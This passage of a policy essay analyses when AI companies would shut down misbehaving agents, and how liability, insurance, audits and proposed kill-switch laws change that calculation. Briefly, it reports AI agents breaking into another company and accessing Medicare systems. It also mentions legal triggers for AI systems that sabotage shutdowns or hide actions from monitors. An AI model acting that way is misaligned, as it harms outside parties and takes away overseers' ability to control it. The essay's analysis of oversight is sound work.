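A company counts even less than *A* when its victims can't make it pay. Customers have contracts and can threaten to leave, but outsiders have to discover the harm, trace it to one company's agent and prove that the company is responsible. Australia learned of the Medicare access only because OpenAI told it.

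Other incidents may never reach a regulator. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

If the company with $100 billion expects to pay for only one in four such losses, it counts a $500 million loss as $125 million. Its threshold for stopping rises from 0.057 to 0.23 percent, although it could easily afford the full amount. The one-in-four figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share.

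Competition raises the cost of stopping. If customers can switch to a rival within minutes, the firm might lose $400,000 of business in a four-hour stop instead of $40,000. Its total cost would rise to $560,000, and with $5 million at stake it would wait until the probability of a real failure reached 16 percent. Society loses little, since the rival gains the business. But if the rival's agents have the same flaw, they could fail in the same way while serving those customers.

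MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. A rule that made all companies stop on the same evidence would remove the cost of losing customers to competitors. The firm's threshold for shutting down would then fall to 4.6 percent.

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to competitors, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for restraint together. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, agreed in September.

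### Can safety pay for itself?

Many people expect the market to close much of this gap. Jackson describes competition in AI as a marathon as well as a sprint, in which countries and firms that prepare for accidents could overtake the early leaders. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicts in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster" and win customers their competitors can't.

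Beall was endorsing a bill and offered no data, but the mechanism is plausible. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy an agent that it can't stop. More reliable agents also save a firm money on repairs, since they wreck fewer databases.

Jackson's argument is stronger for countries than for companies. In the earlier example with benefits of 100 and accident costs of 95, cutting the costs by 5 percent nearly doubles a country's net gain. If the company running the system bears only 20 of the 95, the same 5 percent cut raises its net gain from 80 to 81. The company would have little reason to give up a lead over its rivals for that gain.

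Reputation can make a company more careful than society needs it to be. Suppose a $5 million failure becomes public and costs the firm another $10 million in future business. The firm then counts a $15 million loss and shuts the system down once the probability of failure reaches 1.9 percent. Society's threshold is higher, at 5.7 percent, because competitors would pick up most of the lost business. We should therefore expect companies to be quick to stop small failures that their customers would notice. Reputation gives them much less reason to prevent hidden failures, or a disaster so large that the damages alone would bankrupt them.

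Voluntary insurance has a similar limit. An insurer can offer a lower premium to a firm with a tested shutdown, which gives the firm an immediate reason to install one. But a firm with $100 million in assets has little reason to buy $10 billion of cover, because most of the cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

### How the remedies change the calculation

**Liability** raises the share of the harm a company expects to pay for. If that share rises from a quarter to 100 percent, a shutdown becomes four times as valuable to a company with $100 billion. Liability has much less effect on a company with $100 million facing a $10 billion loss, because the company can pay for only 1 percent of the damage even if it is fully liable.

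RAND's discussion summary *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists safe harbours among its proposed tools. These protect a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. If one condition is a tested shutdown, the company has a reason to install one even if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Once it meets the conditions, it has less reason to do more, so a weak standard could leave the public worse off.

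**Compulsory insurance** raises the amount that victims can collect. Suppose the law requires the small firm to carry enough insurance for victims to collect up to $1 billion, at a premium equal to the expected payouts. With an exponent of 0.7, holding damage to $10 million then saves the firm about $20 million per incident, up from $6.6 million. If victims can collect up to $10 billion, the saving is $46 million.

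This works only if the insurer checks the shutdown and prices the cover accordingly. If every firm pays the same premium, an insured firm has less reason to install a shutdown than an uninsured one, because the insurer pays for its failures. Nuclear insurers sent their own engineers to inspect plants, and AI insurers would need to do something similar. Because the distribution of losses has such a heavy tail, they would also have to limit their cover, which would leave the public to bear the largest losses.

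**Audits** can make a firm pay for a missing safeguard before any disaster happens. The firm spends $1.73 million a year on monitoring and false stops. If a yearly audit has a 50 percent chance of finding that the shutdown doesn't work, and the fine is $5 million, a firm without a working shutdown would pay $2.5 million a year in fines on average. The firm would therefore keep the shutdown working even if it ignored disasters. If the chance of discovery fell below about 35 percent, risking the fine would be cheaper.

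That chance may be falling. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). An auditor can still test whether a shutdown mechanism works without understanding why the model acts as it does, but it is much harder to check whether a monitor misses hidden misbehaviour.

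**A legal duty to be able to stop a system** makes the company build the mechanism even if it expects no gain from it, but the company still decides when to use it. With $500 million at stake, the small firm would still wait until the probability of harm was five times the level at which society would want a stop. Preventing that delay requires a trigger set in advance or someone else with the authority to order a stop.

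One proposal would put part of the shutdown mechanism outside the company's control. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would cut off a system's computing power. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and countries with such chips would have to coordinate.

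### What RAND's panel thought of the options

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a survey of 24 experts in the United States about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The three rounds took place in January and February 2025.

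The panel considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising categories. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. Participants doubted that most categories were desirable or feasible, and they were more sceptical about feasibility at the end than at the start. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

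A mandatory audit could be very effective and still rank far from "most promising" because the experts thought Congress would never pass it. The panel was also small, and it finished more than a year before the incidents of 2026 and the elections that followed.

In an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts judged a broad range of 27 risk-reduction measures to be effective and technically feasible. This more hopeful result is compatible with RAND's because the experts rated the measures themselves, while RAND asked about laws and policies that would give developers a reason to reduce the risk. A company that controls a technically sound shutdown may not use it if the company gains too little from doing so.

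The panel's preferred measures also leave much of the problem unsolved. Disclosure makes it easier to hold a company responsible, but it doesn't increase what the company can pay. Voluntary standards rely on companies to accept costs for the benefit of outsiders.

### Laws that require a stop

The EU has enacted a stop requirement for high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires these systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, according to the extract in humanoversaight's *Article 14*.

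The National Law Review reports that an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

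Article 14 requires that a person be able to stop the system, so a company could comply without automatic shutdown. It would cover a coding agent only if somebody used the agent for one of the high-risk purposes.

California nearly imposed a broader duty in 2024. Gamecytus' *Outcry from big AI firms over California AI kill switch bill* (2024) describes SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers report on their safety testing and build a kill switch into their models. The bill met strong opposition in Silicon Valley, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

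Several federal proposals followed the Hugging Face breach or gained support from it. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Power to stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to stop their systems; the government can order it | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies must install a switch and decide when to use it | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September |
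| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary can suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Under revision in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | National guidelines on monitoring agents and revoking their access | Introduced in the House |

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from producing output and shut it down completely. The bill would also direct the government to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder steps such as slowing a system or switching to an earlier version.

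The Department of Homeland Security could order a stop once it determines, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour would qualify, as would a system sabotaging a shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if nobody was harmed. If damage doubled every hour, it would grow from $100 million to $6.4 billion during a six-hour consultation. The power therefore suits slow incidents, and companies would still need their own automatic stops for fast ones.

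Under the bill, violations could cost up to $2 million a day. That is more than the firm with the agents spends on monitoring and false stops in a year, although the bill would not cover a firm that small. Defying an order to stop could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The government could also take the company to court.

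Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that its sponsors cite. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. One could argue that the testing exclusion no longer applies once the agents break into another company, but the bill doesn't settle this.

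Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide when to shut down their AI systems, so it wouldn't change their thresholds for doing so. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass the bill without a normal vote, a process that a single objection can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His worry is reasonable where nothing can take over from the software, but requiring a fallback as well as a switch would largely address it.

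Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers mandatory monitoring to a shutdown mechanism. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. But if shutting them down is still easy, requiring companies to be ready to do it should cost little. Monitoring alone also wouldn't have stopped the agents on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let them continue.

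The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build new models. As of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and President Trump opposes measures that might hold the industry back.

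### What companies have promised

On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. AP describes its measures as largely voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety. An audit without a penalty influences a company's decisions mainly by affecting its reputation, so the accord's value depends heavily on whether the auditors publish their findings.

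OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a more concrete change because it requires staff to pause the agents unless they can show that an alarm is false. Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would act without waiting for a person. Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown.

Both companies can change these procedures whenever they like. The pressure to do so would be greatest after a series of false stops, when customers were leaving for a rival with a less sensitive alarm.
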